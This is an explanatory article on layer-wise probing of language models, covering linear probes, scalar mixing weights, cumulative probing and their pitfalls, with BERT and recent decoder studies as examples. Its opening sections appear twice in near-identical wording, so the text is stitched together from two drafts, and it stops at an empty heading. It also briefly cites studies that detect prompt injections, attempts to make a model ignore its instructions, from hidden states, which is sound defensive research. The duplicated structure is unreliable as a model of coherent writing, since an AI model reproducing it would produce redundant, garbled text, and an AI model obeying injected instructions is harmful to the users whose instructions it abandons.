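# Layer-wise probing of language models: finding the layers that carry a task and the layers that are redundant for it

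## What is a probe, and what does it mean to probe a model layer by layer?

Layer-wise probing is a method for finding out what information a neural language model holds at each stage of its processing. The model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them in a series of steps called layers. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they encode, say, that a word is a verb, but a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict this from the vectors alone. If the probe does well on text outside its training data, the vectors must contain information it can use to make the prediction. Researchers can train one probe per layer and compare the scores to see how easy the answer is to get from each layer's vectors.

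### Tokens, layers and the running sum

Today's best-known language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Much of the early probing work was on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Newer models are far larger, but BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, is still a convenient example.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). For each token, the embedding layer looks up a vector of 768 numbers, then adds two more vectors, one for the token's position and one for which of two possible input passages it belongs to. The sum is the token's hidden state at layer 0. It contains no information about the neighbouring words. In "she left early" and "the left shoe", the word "left" is at the same position, so its layer-0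 vector is identical in both, and no probe on that vector could distinguish the verb from the adjective.

Context comes in with the twelve layers that follow. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every token, a weighted combination of information from the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector: each computes an update of the same length and adds it to what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole layer comes to

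hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the update from attention and fₗ the update from the feed-forward part. The hidden state after layer 12 is therefore the original embedding plus twenty-four updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer actively deletes it. A probe on layer 9 thus sees what nine layers and the embedding have accumulated. It does not see the ninth layer's own contribution in isolation, a fact that causes a good deal of trouble later.

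Early transformers normalised the vector after each part of a layer had added its update, whereas modern ones normalise only the copy that goes into each part, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In a modern model, subtracting the hidden state before a layer from the one after it therefore gives exactly what the layer added, but in BERT, which follows the early design, it gives only an approximation.

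Layer numbers often cause confusion because papers count layers differently. Elhage and colleagues treat attention layers and feed-forward layers as separate. Devlin and colleagues count each pair as one layer, so BERT-base has twelve, and the same usage appears in recent probing work. The embeddings add a thirteenth set of vectors. Hugging Face's *BERT*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source library, also lists one set of hidden states for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore yields 13 × 20 vectors of 768 numbers each, or just under 200,000 numbers.

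BERT is an encoder, whose attention lets a token's hidden state depend on the words both before and after it. OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are decoders, which generate text by predicting the next token. Their attention excludes later tokens. In a decoder, the hidden state of "Light" at any given layer is therefore the same in "Light the fire" and "Light rain fell", because the words that clarify its meaning come after it. In BERT, the two hidden states can differ from layer 1 onwards.

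In a decoder, the choice of which token to probe matters a great deal, because only the last token has access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes this of Gaperon, a Llama-type decoder with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A weak score on an early token may be due more to the input that token lacked than to the layer.

### How a probe is trained and scored

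Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of BERT-base encodes which words belong to the names of organisations. The researcher takes text in which people have already marked those names and splits it into a training part and a held-out part. They then freeze the model, which means fixing all 110 million of its weights, run every sentence through it, and store the layer-6 vectors with their labels. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes this as the most common way to link parts of a network to linguistic properties.

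Freezing the model ensures that the probe's score describes the original model. If training could also adjust the model's weights, the model would start to learn the task, and the score would describe the altered model. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, remarks that fine-tuning BERT, that is, training its own weights further on the task, would usually give better performance than a probe does. A probe is meant to measure the model, so lower performance is acceptable. Freezing also saves computation, because the large model has to process the data only once. The researcher can then train any number of probes on the stored vectors, and each probe needs little computation.

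A label does not always correspond to a single token. BERT may split a word into several pieces, in which case Devlin and colleagues used the vector of the first piece. If the label belongs to a phrase, the researcher has to combine several vectors into one, for instance by averaging them. In *What do you learn from context?* (2019), Tenney, Xia and colleagues combined them with learned weights and used only the vectors inside the phrase. For a sentence that mentions Disney, their probe received the vector for "Disney" and had to predict the label "organisation". This tested whether the vector carried information about the rest of the sentence, since the probe had no other access to it.

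To probe for a label on a whole sentence, one can average the vectors of all its tokens or, in a decoder, take the last token's vector. BERT puts a special marker token at the start of every input, and the marker's final hidden state serves as a summary of the input in classification tasks. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. The "pooled" output in the Hugging Face library is the marker's vector after one more trained transformation. Two studies of "the last layer" may therefore have probed different vectors.

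The simplest probe is linear. In the formula of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, it computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the stored vector. W holds one row of 768 weights for each possible label, and b one extra number per label. Multiplying and adding gives each label a raw score, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probability. A probe with nine labels has 6,921 adjustable numbers, tiny beside the model it measures. Training it is also a convex problem, so there are no poor local solutions for it to get stuck in. That helps when comparing layers, since a low score at layer 3 is then unlikely to be an accident of training.

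A linear probe can only separate labels with flat boundaries. A nonlinear probe, such as the small two-layer neural network that Tenney and colleagues used, can use curved boundaries and so extract information that a linear probe misses. But a stronger probe may be learning the task on its own from the hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that some researchers advocate linear probes, while Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. If this disagreement can be resolved, I think the answer depends on what the probe is for.

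## What is a probe, and what does it mean to probe a model layer by layer?

Layer-wise probing is a way to find out what information a language model holds at each stage of its processing. The model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them in a series of steps called layers. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they encode, say, that a word is a verb, so a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict this from the vectors alone. If the probe does well on text outside its training data, the vectors must contain information from which it can work out the answer. Training one probe per layer and comparing their scores shows how easy the answer is to extract at each layer.

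### Tokens, layers and the running sum

Today's best-known language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Much of the early probing work was on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Newer models are far larger, but BERT's smaller version, BERT-base, is still a convenient example.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). For each token, the embedding layer looks up a vector of 768 numbers, then adds two more vectors, one for the token's position and one for which of two possible input passages it belongs to. The sum is the token's hidden state at layer 0. This vector contains no information about the neighbouring words. In "she left early" and "the left shoe", the word "left" is in the same position, so its layer-0 vector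 is identical in both, and no probe on that vector could tell the verb from the adjective.

Context comes in with the twelve layers that follow. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for every token, a weighted combination of information from the tokens' vectors. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector: each computes an update of the same length and adds it to what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole layer comes to

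hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the update from attention and fₗ the update from the feed-forward part. The hidden state after layer 12 is therefore the original embedding plus twenty-four updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer deletes it. A probe on layer 9 thus sees what the embedding and nine layers have accumulated, which makes it hard to credit the ninth layer with the result.

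Early transformers such as BERT rescale, or normalise, the vector after each part adds its update, whereas modern ones normalise only the input to each part (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In a modern model, subtracting the hidden state before a layer from the one after it therefore gives exactly what the layer added. In BERT, the difference also includes the effect of normalisation.

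Layer numbers often cause confusion because papers count layers differently. Elhage and colleagues treat attention layers and feed-forward layers as separate, while Devlin and colleagues count each pair as one layer, which gives BERT-base twelve. The embeddings add a thirteenth set of vectors. The *BERT* documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used open-source library likewise lists the hidden states as one set for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore yields 13 × 20 vectors of 768 numbers each, just under 200,000 numbers in all.

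BERT is an encoder whose attention runs in both directions, so a token's hidden state can draw on the words before and after it. OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are decoders, which generate text by predicting the next token, and their attention reaches only backwards. In a decoder, the hidden state of "Light" is the same at every layer in "Light the fire" and "Light rain fell", because attention cannot reach the later words that would settle its meaning. In BERT, the two hidden states can differ from layer 1 onwards.

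In a decoder, the choice of which token to probe matters a lot, because only the last token has access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes this for Gaperon, a Llama-type decoder with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A weak score on an early token may reflect the limited input available to that token more than what the layer can do.

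### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of BERT-base encodes which words belong to the names of organisations. The researcher takes text in which people have already marked those names and splits it into a training part and a held-out part. They then freeze the model, which means fixing all 110 million of its weights, run every sentence through it, and store the layer-6 vectors with their labels. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe this as the most common way of linking parts of a network to linguistic properties.

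The model's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. If training also adjusted them, the model would start to learn the task, and the score would describe the altered model instead of the original. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, remarks that fine-tuning BERT, which means training its own weights further on the task, would usually perform better than a probe. But probing aims to measure the original model, not to perform well. Freezing also saves compute, because the researcher can run the large model once and then train any number of probes on the stored vectors, which takes little compute.

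Labels do not always line up with tokens. BERT may split a word into several pieces, in which case Devlin and colleagues used the vector of the first piece. When a label belongs to a phrase, the researcher has to pool several vectors into one, for instance by averaging them. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used learned weights to pool only the vectors inside the phrase. For a sentence that mentions Disney, their probe received the vector for "Disney" and had to predict the label "organisation". Any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through that vector, which is what they wanted to test.

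To probe for a label on a whole sentence, researchers can average the vectors of all its tokens or, in a decoder, use the last token's vector. BERT also puts a special marker token at the start of every input, and the marker's final hidden state serves as a summary of the input in classification tasks. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. The "pooled" output in the Hugging Face library is the marker's vector after one more trained transformation. Two studies of "the last layer" may therefore have probed different vectors.

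The simplest probe is linear. In the formula of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, it computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the stored vector. W holds one row of 768 weights for each possible label, and b one extra number per label. Multiplying and adding gives each label a raw score, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probability. A probe with nine labels has 6,921 adjustable numbers, tiny beside the model it measures. Training it is also a convex problem, so there are no poor local solutions for it to get stuck in. That helps when comparing layers, since a low score at layer 3 is then less likely to be an accident of training.

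A linear probe can only separate labels with flat boundaries. A nonlinear probe, such as the small two-layer neural network of Tenney and colleagues, can draw curved ones and so extract information that a linear probe misses, but it may also learn the task for itself. According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), some researchers advocate linear probes, while Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Advocates of linear probes seem to want to measure easily accessible information, while Pimentel and colleagues seem to want to measure all of it. In a few studies, complex probes scored higher throughout but ranked the representations in the same order as linear probes did. That ranking can change when researchers correct for memorisation with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary.

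The last step is to score the probe on the held-out text. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it misleads when one label is rare. If 50 of 1,000 tokens belong to organisation names, a probe that always answers "no" reaches 95% accuracy and has found nothing. F1 guards against this. It combines precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that the probe finds:

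F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that answers "yes" 60 times and is right 40 of those times has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73, although its accuracy is 97%. A probe that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero.

Even a sound probe score can only be judged against a baseline. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. One useful baseline is the score at layer 0. Tenney and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the embeddings to measure how well it could do from the words alone, without any context.

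Devlin and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison for BERT-base, on a standard test of recognising names. With the model frozen, a classifier reached an F1 of 91.0 using the embeddings, 94.9 using the last layer and 95.6 using the second-to-last layer, so most of the score was available before any of BERT's layers had run. But the classifier was a recurrent network, which is more powerful than a simple probe. It passed information along the sentence in both directions, so it could gather context even from the embeddings. The 4.6-point gap between the embeddings and the second-to-last layer therefore probably understates what BERT's own layers contribute.

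### Where the method came from

Researchers began using classifiers to read properties out of vectors a little before transformers appeared. Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 studies, by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, on word vectors that did not depend on context. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight trained classifiers to predict syntactic properties from the hidden states of systems that translated English into French and German. They found that the lower layer kept more local features while the upper layer held more global, abstract ones.

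In the same year, Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of image recognition models. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last point they measured, with almost no increases in between.

Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though the last layer holds no more information about the label than the raw pixels do. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that processing a signal can never increase the information it carries about the label. Alain and Bengio explain that the layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use, and the probe measures that form. In language models, most probes see the vector of one token and not the whole input.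 Attention brings in information from other tokens, so that vector can gain information it did not have before, as the vector for "left" does when "she" or "the" enters the sum. A rising curve for a language model can therefore mean that the information became easier for a linear classifier to use or that the token's vector gained information.

Tenney and colleagues extended probing to BERT and the first GPT, and researchers still use it. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) applies a separate linear probe to the embeddings and to every layer of GPT-2-style decoders to track how the models learn an artificial grammar.

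### Three questions about a layer

A researcher who asks where a model does a task may want to know at which layers a probe can read the relevant information out, which layer adds it, or where the model uses it. These questions need different experiments, and a curve of probe scores by layer directly answers only the first.

Training one probe per layer shows only where the information is readable. If the probes for layers 4 to 12 all score 95%, a probe can read the label from any of those layers.

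The nine layers may not all have contributed. Layer 4 may have added all the information, which then stayed in the residual stream through the later layers. To find out which layer adds the information, one has to compare layers, for example by giving a probe several layers at once and checking whether adding another improves its score.

A probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because the probe is not part of the model. Belinkov and Glass cite a 2017 study of a translation system by Eva Vanmassenhove and colleagues. A classifier could predict the tense of a sentence from the system's internal vectors about 90% of the time, yet the system's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. To learn where a model relies on a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene by changing a hidden state or removing a layer, then observe how the output changes.

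## How does probing each layer separately differ from probing layers cumulatively?

Single-layer probing trains one probe per layer on that layer's hidden states alone. Cumulative probing also trains one probe per layer, but gives each probe the hidden states of all earlier layers as well. Single-layer scores show how well a probe can perform the task using each layer by itself, while cumulative scores show the depth at which adding more layers stops helping. The two methods can give different results for the same model because a later hidden state may no longer contain information that an earlier one did.

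### One layer at a time

Single-layer probing of BERT-base takes thirteen probes, one on the embeddings (layer 0) and one on each of the twelve layers above. The probes have the same design and use the same training and test text, so any difference in score should come from the hidden states. In a plot of score against depth, the rise above the layer-0 score shows how much context helps, and the peak is the layer from which this kind of probe predicts the label best. If the curve is flat around the peak, several layers would do about equally well and the exact position of the peak means little.

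*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to eight open models. It tests whether an AI agent's hidden states reveal that the material it has just retrieved contains planted instructions. It trains linear probes and scores them by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). High-scoring layers were usually next to each other, but the peak was at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, so the best layer in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another.

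The peak score also tends to be slightly too high, because the highest of dozens of layer scores is probably partly due to chance. Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer by its score on the test data. That is fine for describing a curve, but for practical use they suggest choosing the layer on a small separate set. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which covers Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, treats the best probe in each model as an upper bound and compares it with a fixed rule of probing at 60% of the model's depth.

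A more basic weakness of probing each layer separately is that one hidden state may hold only part of what the model has computed. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) give two reasons in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, a follow-up to the study with the Disney example: information about a phrase may be spread across several layers, and later layers may discard some of it. If the probe on layer 9 scores badly, we can't tell from that score alone whether the model has not yet computed the information or has already discarded it.

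### Mixing layers with learned weights

Tenney and colleagues therefore gave their probe access to all layers at once. They used a technique called the scalar mix, which comes from ELMo, a language model from 2018. It combines a token's hidden states into one vector:

m = γ × Σ sₗhₗ, summed over l = 0, 1, …, L

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state at layer l, L is the last layer, and sₗ is the weight of layer l. The factor γ makes the whole vector longer or shorter. The weights come from a softmax over one adjustable number wₗ per layer:

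sₗ = exp(wₗ) / Σ exp(wₖ), summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

This keeps every weight positive and makes the weights add up to one. The weights are trained together with the probe, so each task gets its own mix. For BERT-base, the mix adds only fourteen parameters to the probe, thirteen for the layers and one for γ.

Tenney and colleagues take a high weight as evidence that the layer contains more information relevant to the task. They summarise the weights by their centre of gravity, which is the average layer number, with each layer counted according to its weight:

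centre of gravity = Σ l × sₗ, summed over l = 0, 1, …, L

A hypothetical model with layers 0 to 4 and weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15 would have a centre of gravity of 0 + 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.25. The same value could come from weights concentrated around layer 2 or from two separate groups of layers, one early and one late. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from uniform.

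Researchers still use learned weights to infer which layers a system relies on. *HydraQE* (2026) describes a system for judging speech translations whose learned mix of layers put most of its weight on layers 16 to 24 and almost none on the lowest and highest layers. The paper takes this as a sign that the system draws on the model's representation of meaning. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) instead learns weights for convenience, combining all the layers of a frozen model so that nobody has to pick one by hand.

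### Adding layers one by one

The weights do not show how many layers a probe needs to get the answer right. To find out, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, P₀ to P_L. Probe P₀ gets only the embeddings, P₁ gets layers 0 and 1, and so on until P_L gets everything. Each uses a scalar mix, so the later probes are barely larger than the earlier ones. The differential score of a layer is the change in test score when that layer joins the mix:

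Δₗ = Score(Pₗ) − Score(Pₗ₋₁)

The expected layer is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its differential score:

expected layer = Σ (l × Δₗ) / Σ Δₗ, both sums over l = 1, 2, …, L

The lower sum is the last probe's score minus the first's. Tenney and colleagues interpret the expected layer as roughly the depth at which the probe first gets an example right, counting only examples that need context and that the probe gets right at some depth. Leaving out layer 0 matters because many examples need no context. In BERT-base, a probe on the embeddings already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right.

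A researcher can also concatenate the layers, joining their vectors end to end. For the first three layers of BERT-base, the probe then receives 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers per token and has a separate weight for each. This makes it more flexible than a linear probe on a scalar mix, which has to use the same pattern of weights for every layer, only scaled up or down. With concatenation, the probe can use one pattern for layer 3 and a different one for layer 7. It can also subtract one layer from the next to isolate what the later layer added, which a scalar mix cannot do because its weights are all positive.

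Concatenating the layers requires a larger probe. For BERT-base, a nine-label linear probe has 6,921 trainable parameters on a single layer and 6,935 on a weighted sum of all thirteen sets of vectors, but 89,865 on their concatenation. Unlike a weighted sum, however, concatenation can combine layers of different widths. *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?* (2020), which studied multilingual sentence encoders using both single-layer probes and a scalar mix, had to leave layer 0 out of the mix because one model's embeddings had a different width from its later layers.

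### A worked example

The accuracies in this table are invented. They describe a model with an embedding layer and four more layers, and the cumulative probes use concatenation.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer accuracy (%) | 60 | 75 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Cumulative accuracy (%) | 60 | 77 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Differential score (points) | – | 17 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

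The single-layer curve peaks at layer 2. The differential scores add up to 26 points, which is the gap between 86 and 60, and the expected layer is

(1 × 17 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 26 = 36/26 ≈ 1.4

Layer 2 is the best single layer to probe, even though most of the improvement has come by layer 1, which brings the largest gain. Layer 2 does better because it retains most of that gain and adds to it.

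At layer 3, the single-layer score falls by two points while the cumulative score rises by one. Layer 3 seems to make some new information available while making some old information harder to read. The cumulative probe can still get the old information from layer 2, but a probe on layer 3 alone cannot. Measuring differences this small requires a large test set, though, because with 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

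Layer 4 has a differential score of zero, yet a probe on it alone reaches 74%, well above the 60% of the embeddings. The layer contains plenty of information about the label, but the earlier layers had already supplied all of it. Cumulative probing attributes each piece of information to the earliest layer that provides it, so a layer with a low differential score may contain little information about the label or may only repeat what earlier layers provided. Conditional probing generalises this comparison by letting the researcher choose which layers to use as the baseline.

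A similar mismatch appeared in BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. For many tasks, Tenney and colleagues found the highest differential scores in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that a probe can guess many easy examples from shallow statistics in the early layers but needs later layers for the hard ones. The highest weights tended to be at or just after the last layer that improved the score. Both measures ranked the tasks similarly by depth, and Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT handles grammar before meaning. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues have since disputed that conclusion.

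### Why mixing weights can mislead

A mixing weight multiplies a layer's vector, so the size of the weight depends on the vector's length. Suppose two layers are equally useful, but the first has vectors ten times as long as the second. For the layers to contribute equally to the sum, their weights must be about 0.09 and 0.91. Anyone who reads the weights as importance would conclude that the second layer matters ten times as much.

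An earlier study concluded from the weights given to each layer that XLNet, a model from 2019, relies heavily on its embedding layer to work out which phrases refer to the same thing. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that the embedding layer's vectors are far shorter than those of the other layers, so its large weight was probably making up for that. BERT's vectors are much more even in length, so its weights are less exposed to this problem, although Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences might matter. Researchers can rescale all the layers to a common length before mixing them, but Fayyaz and colleagues compared models by probing each layer separately.

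Even after rescaling, mixing weights may give only a rough idea of which layers do well alone. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) compared the weights with single-layer scores in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two families of speech models. In the large versions, the last layer had very small values and an extremely large weight, even though it was of little use in wav2vec 2.0. The paper therefore repeated the comparison with normalised layers. The rank correlation between weights and single-layer scores, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was then 0.39 for recognising speech sounds and 0.49 for identifying the speaker. For converting one voice into another it was −0.69, so layers with high weights tended to do worse alone.

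Some mismatch between a layer's weight and its score when probed alone is natural, because a layer that does well alone may add little to a mix that already contains its neighbour. But similar neighbours also make the weights arbitrary. If layers 8 and 9 hold nearly the same vector, weights of 0.4 and 0.1 give almost the same mix as 0.1 and 0.4, so both fit the training data about equally well.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained scalar-mix probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to predict whether the model's answer to a question was correct. Probes with equal, fixed weights for all layers did about as well as probes with learned weights. The learned weights varied less between probes trained on different languages than between runs of the same training with different random starting points. When the probes used the last token of the answer, the learned weights were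 lower for early layers and higher for middle ones, but their exact values meant little.

They then tested the layers more directly by removing three neighbouring layers at a time from the mix, or shuffling those layers' vectors between examples, and measuring how the probe's score changed. Removing middle layers lowered the score most. The pattern was nearly the same for learned and equal weights, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 for the measures of how well the probe separated right answers from wrong ones. Removal is therefore a better guide than the weights to which layers a probe depends on. However, it changes only the probe's input, not the language model.

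### When more layers lower the score

Adding a layer to a cumulative probe can lower its score, even though the new probe could ignore that layer and do exactly what the previous probe did. The extra layer may contain patterns that help on the training text by coincidence but fail on new text, so the probe overfits. Tenney and colleagues saw this mainly in the last one or two layers of BERT-large.

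Such drops also distort the expected layer, because its formula multiplies each change in score by the layer number. Suppose that in the invented example the last cumulative score fell from 86 to 84. The differential score of layer 4 would be −2, and the expected layer would become (17 + 16 + 3 − 8) / 24, or about 1.2 instead of 1.4. The drop at layer 4 would move the average towards the start of the model, even though the scores for layers 1 to 3 had not changed. The effect can be larger in a deeper model, since the same two-point drop at layer 24 would count six times as much in the numerator as at layer 4.

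Concatenating layers increases the risk of overfitting, because each layer adds inputs to the probe while the number of training examples stays the same. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training text. The researcher has to choose the penalty's strength, and a strength that suits a probe on thirty layers may be wrong for a probe on one. A small gain from concatenation may therefore come from the added layers or from the choice of penalty strength.

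### Both methods on the same Dutch models

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, ran single-layer and cumulative probes side by side. They compared BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, with multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both have twelve layers. The probes covered four tasks on six Dutch datasets: part-of-speech tagging and grammatical relations on two datasets each, named entities, and coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The cumulative probes used scalar mixes.

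In the mixes of all layers, the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then fell, and the peak came earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. de Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers have to turn their generalisations back into particular words, because BERT learns by filling in missing words. For tagging and grammatical relations, the weights were similar whether the text came from Wikipedia or newspapers. The weights also formed smooth curves, although the probe has no information about layer order. This smoothness is some evidence that the weights reflect something real, but it does not show that the exact values are right, because neighbouring layers with similar vectors would also receive similar weights in training.

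The cumulative scores mostly rose through the early layers and levelled off towards the end, with a few small drops that the authors attribute to overfitting. Single-layer scores sometimes fell at a layer where the cumulative score rose, as at layer 3 in the invented example. The authors interpret this as the model discarding some information to make room for new information. This fits the scores, but the changes could be very small. On named entities, the lowest accuracy was already 97.9% and the highest 99.1%, so no layer could add much. On coreference, the range was wider, from 63.0% to 72.9%.

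If layers trade one kind of information for another, probes on different layers should make different mistakes even when their overall scores are similar. To check this, de Vries and colleagues looked at the part-of-speech errors that their 26 single-layer probes, thirteen for each model, made on the Wikipedia text. On 85% of the test tokens, all 26 probes gave the right tag. They examined the remaining 1,720 tokens, which at least one probe had tagged incorrectly.

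The mistakes changed with depth. Scores for words from small, fixed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, improved over about six layers and then mostly held steady. Scores for adjectives and adverbs improved at first but fell in later layers, while scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns. Early probes often misclassified proper nouns as pronouns or auxiliary verbs. Later probes did this less often but confused nouns with adjectives more.

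The probes' tags for some words changed from correct to incorrect and back across layers. For example, in a phrase about "the free but responsible" person, BERTje's probes mistook the Dutch conjunction "maar" ("but") for an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 but tagged it correctly at the others. Some of this variation is probably chance, since two probes trained separately on the same layer would also disagree about some hard words. Six of the tags fluctuated so randomly from layer to layer that de Vries and colleagues left them out of their plots. The decline for adjectives and adverbs is more convincing because it appeared in both models and continued over several layers. The researchers conclude that anyone who uses BERT's hidden states as input to another system should combine several layers instead of taking the single best one.

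### Do several layers beat the best one?

Later studies give mixed support to that advice, and their results depend heavily on which single layer they use for comparison. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to detect harmful requests and prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. In one experiment on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, they compared classifiers on single layers with classifiers on each layer concatenated with all the earlier ones. They report that concatenation had little to no effect.

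The test covered only one model and one prompt-injection dataset. A classifier on layer 12 alone reached an F1 of 0.98, and one on layer 1 reached 0.96, so adding layers could not have improved the score much, whatever information they contained.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used probes for a harder task, predicting whether a model would fail a question without a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. In all six of their Qwen3 and Llama models, a probe on all layers concatenated had an AUROC between 0.024 and 0.033 higher than the better of two single-layer probes, one on the middle layer and one on the last. In Qwen3-14B, for example, it scored 0.957, against 0.920 for the middle layer and 0.929 for the last. They conclude that the information is distributed across the network.

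The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Sun and colleagues did not report the best single layer. Another layer might have matched the concatenated probe. The regularisation penalty may also have contributed to the gap. The concatenated probes had between 59,392 and 663,552 inputs and only 900 training examples, so they needed strong regularisation. With the weakest penalty tried, the concatenated probe on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.894 to 0.863, the same score as the last-layer probe. Sun and colleagues used a strong penalty throughout the paper, and it may have been too strong for single-layer probes, which have far fewer inputs.

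In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, the base version of wav2vec 2.0 had an error rate of 28.4% at recognising speech sounds with its last layer, and 5.7% with a weighted sum of all layers. But the best single layer sometimes beat the weighted sum, and in voice conversion it did so for every model tested. A voice conversion system has to discard the original speaker's voice, and the extra layers reintroduce information about that voice.

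These results suggest that combining layers is a good way to avoid relying on a bad one, but a less reliable way to outperform the best one. A scalar mix also needs only one training run, whereas finding the best layer needs a run for every layer, which takes a lot of compute when the probes are large.

A middle option is to combine only the layers whose individual probes perform best. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses this approach to detect false statements by language models. It scores every layer by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn as test data, then averages the predictions of the five best single-layer probes. In Qwen2.5-7B, these came from five consecutive layers, 16 to 20. Each probe stays small, and there are no mixing weights to learn or interpret.

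Even so, the layers that do best alone need not be the most useful in combination. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports on classifiers that use one feature from each layer to detect whether a model is answering from memory or from a text it has been given. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, layer 14 had the best single-layer probe, but removing its feature from the combined classifier raised the score by 0.060. Chance may account for part of that increase, since there were only 250 examples. Across the models tested, no single removal lowered the score by more than 0.006, so the other layers could almost entirely replace whatever any one layer contributed.

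## How can a probe measure what one layer adds to the others?

A cumulative probe measures what a layer adds to all the layers before it. Researchers often want a narrower comparison, with only the embeddings or only the previous layer. They can make this comparison by subtracting one probe score from another, but an objection from information theory implies that a layer cannot add any information.

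### The data-processing objection

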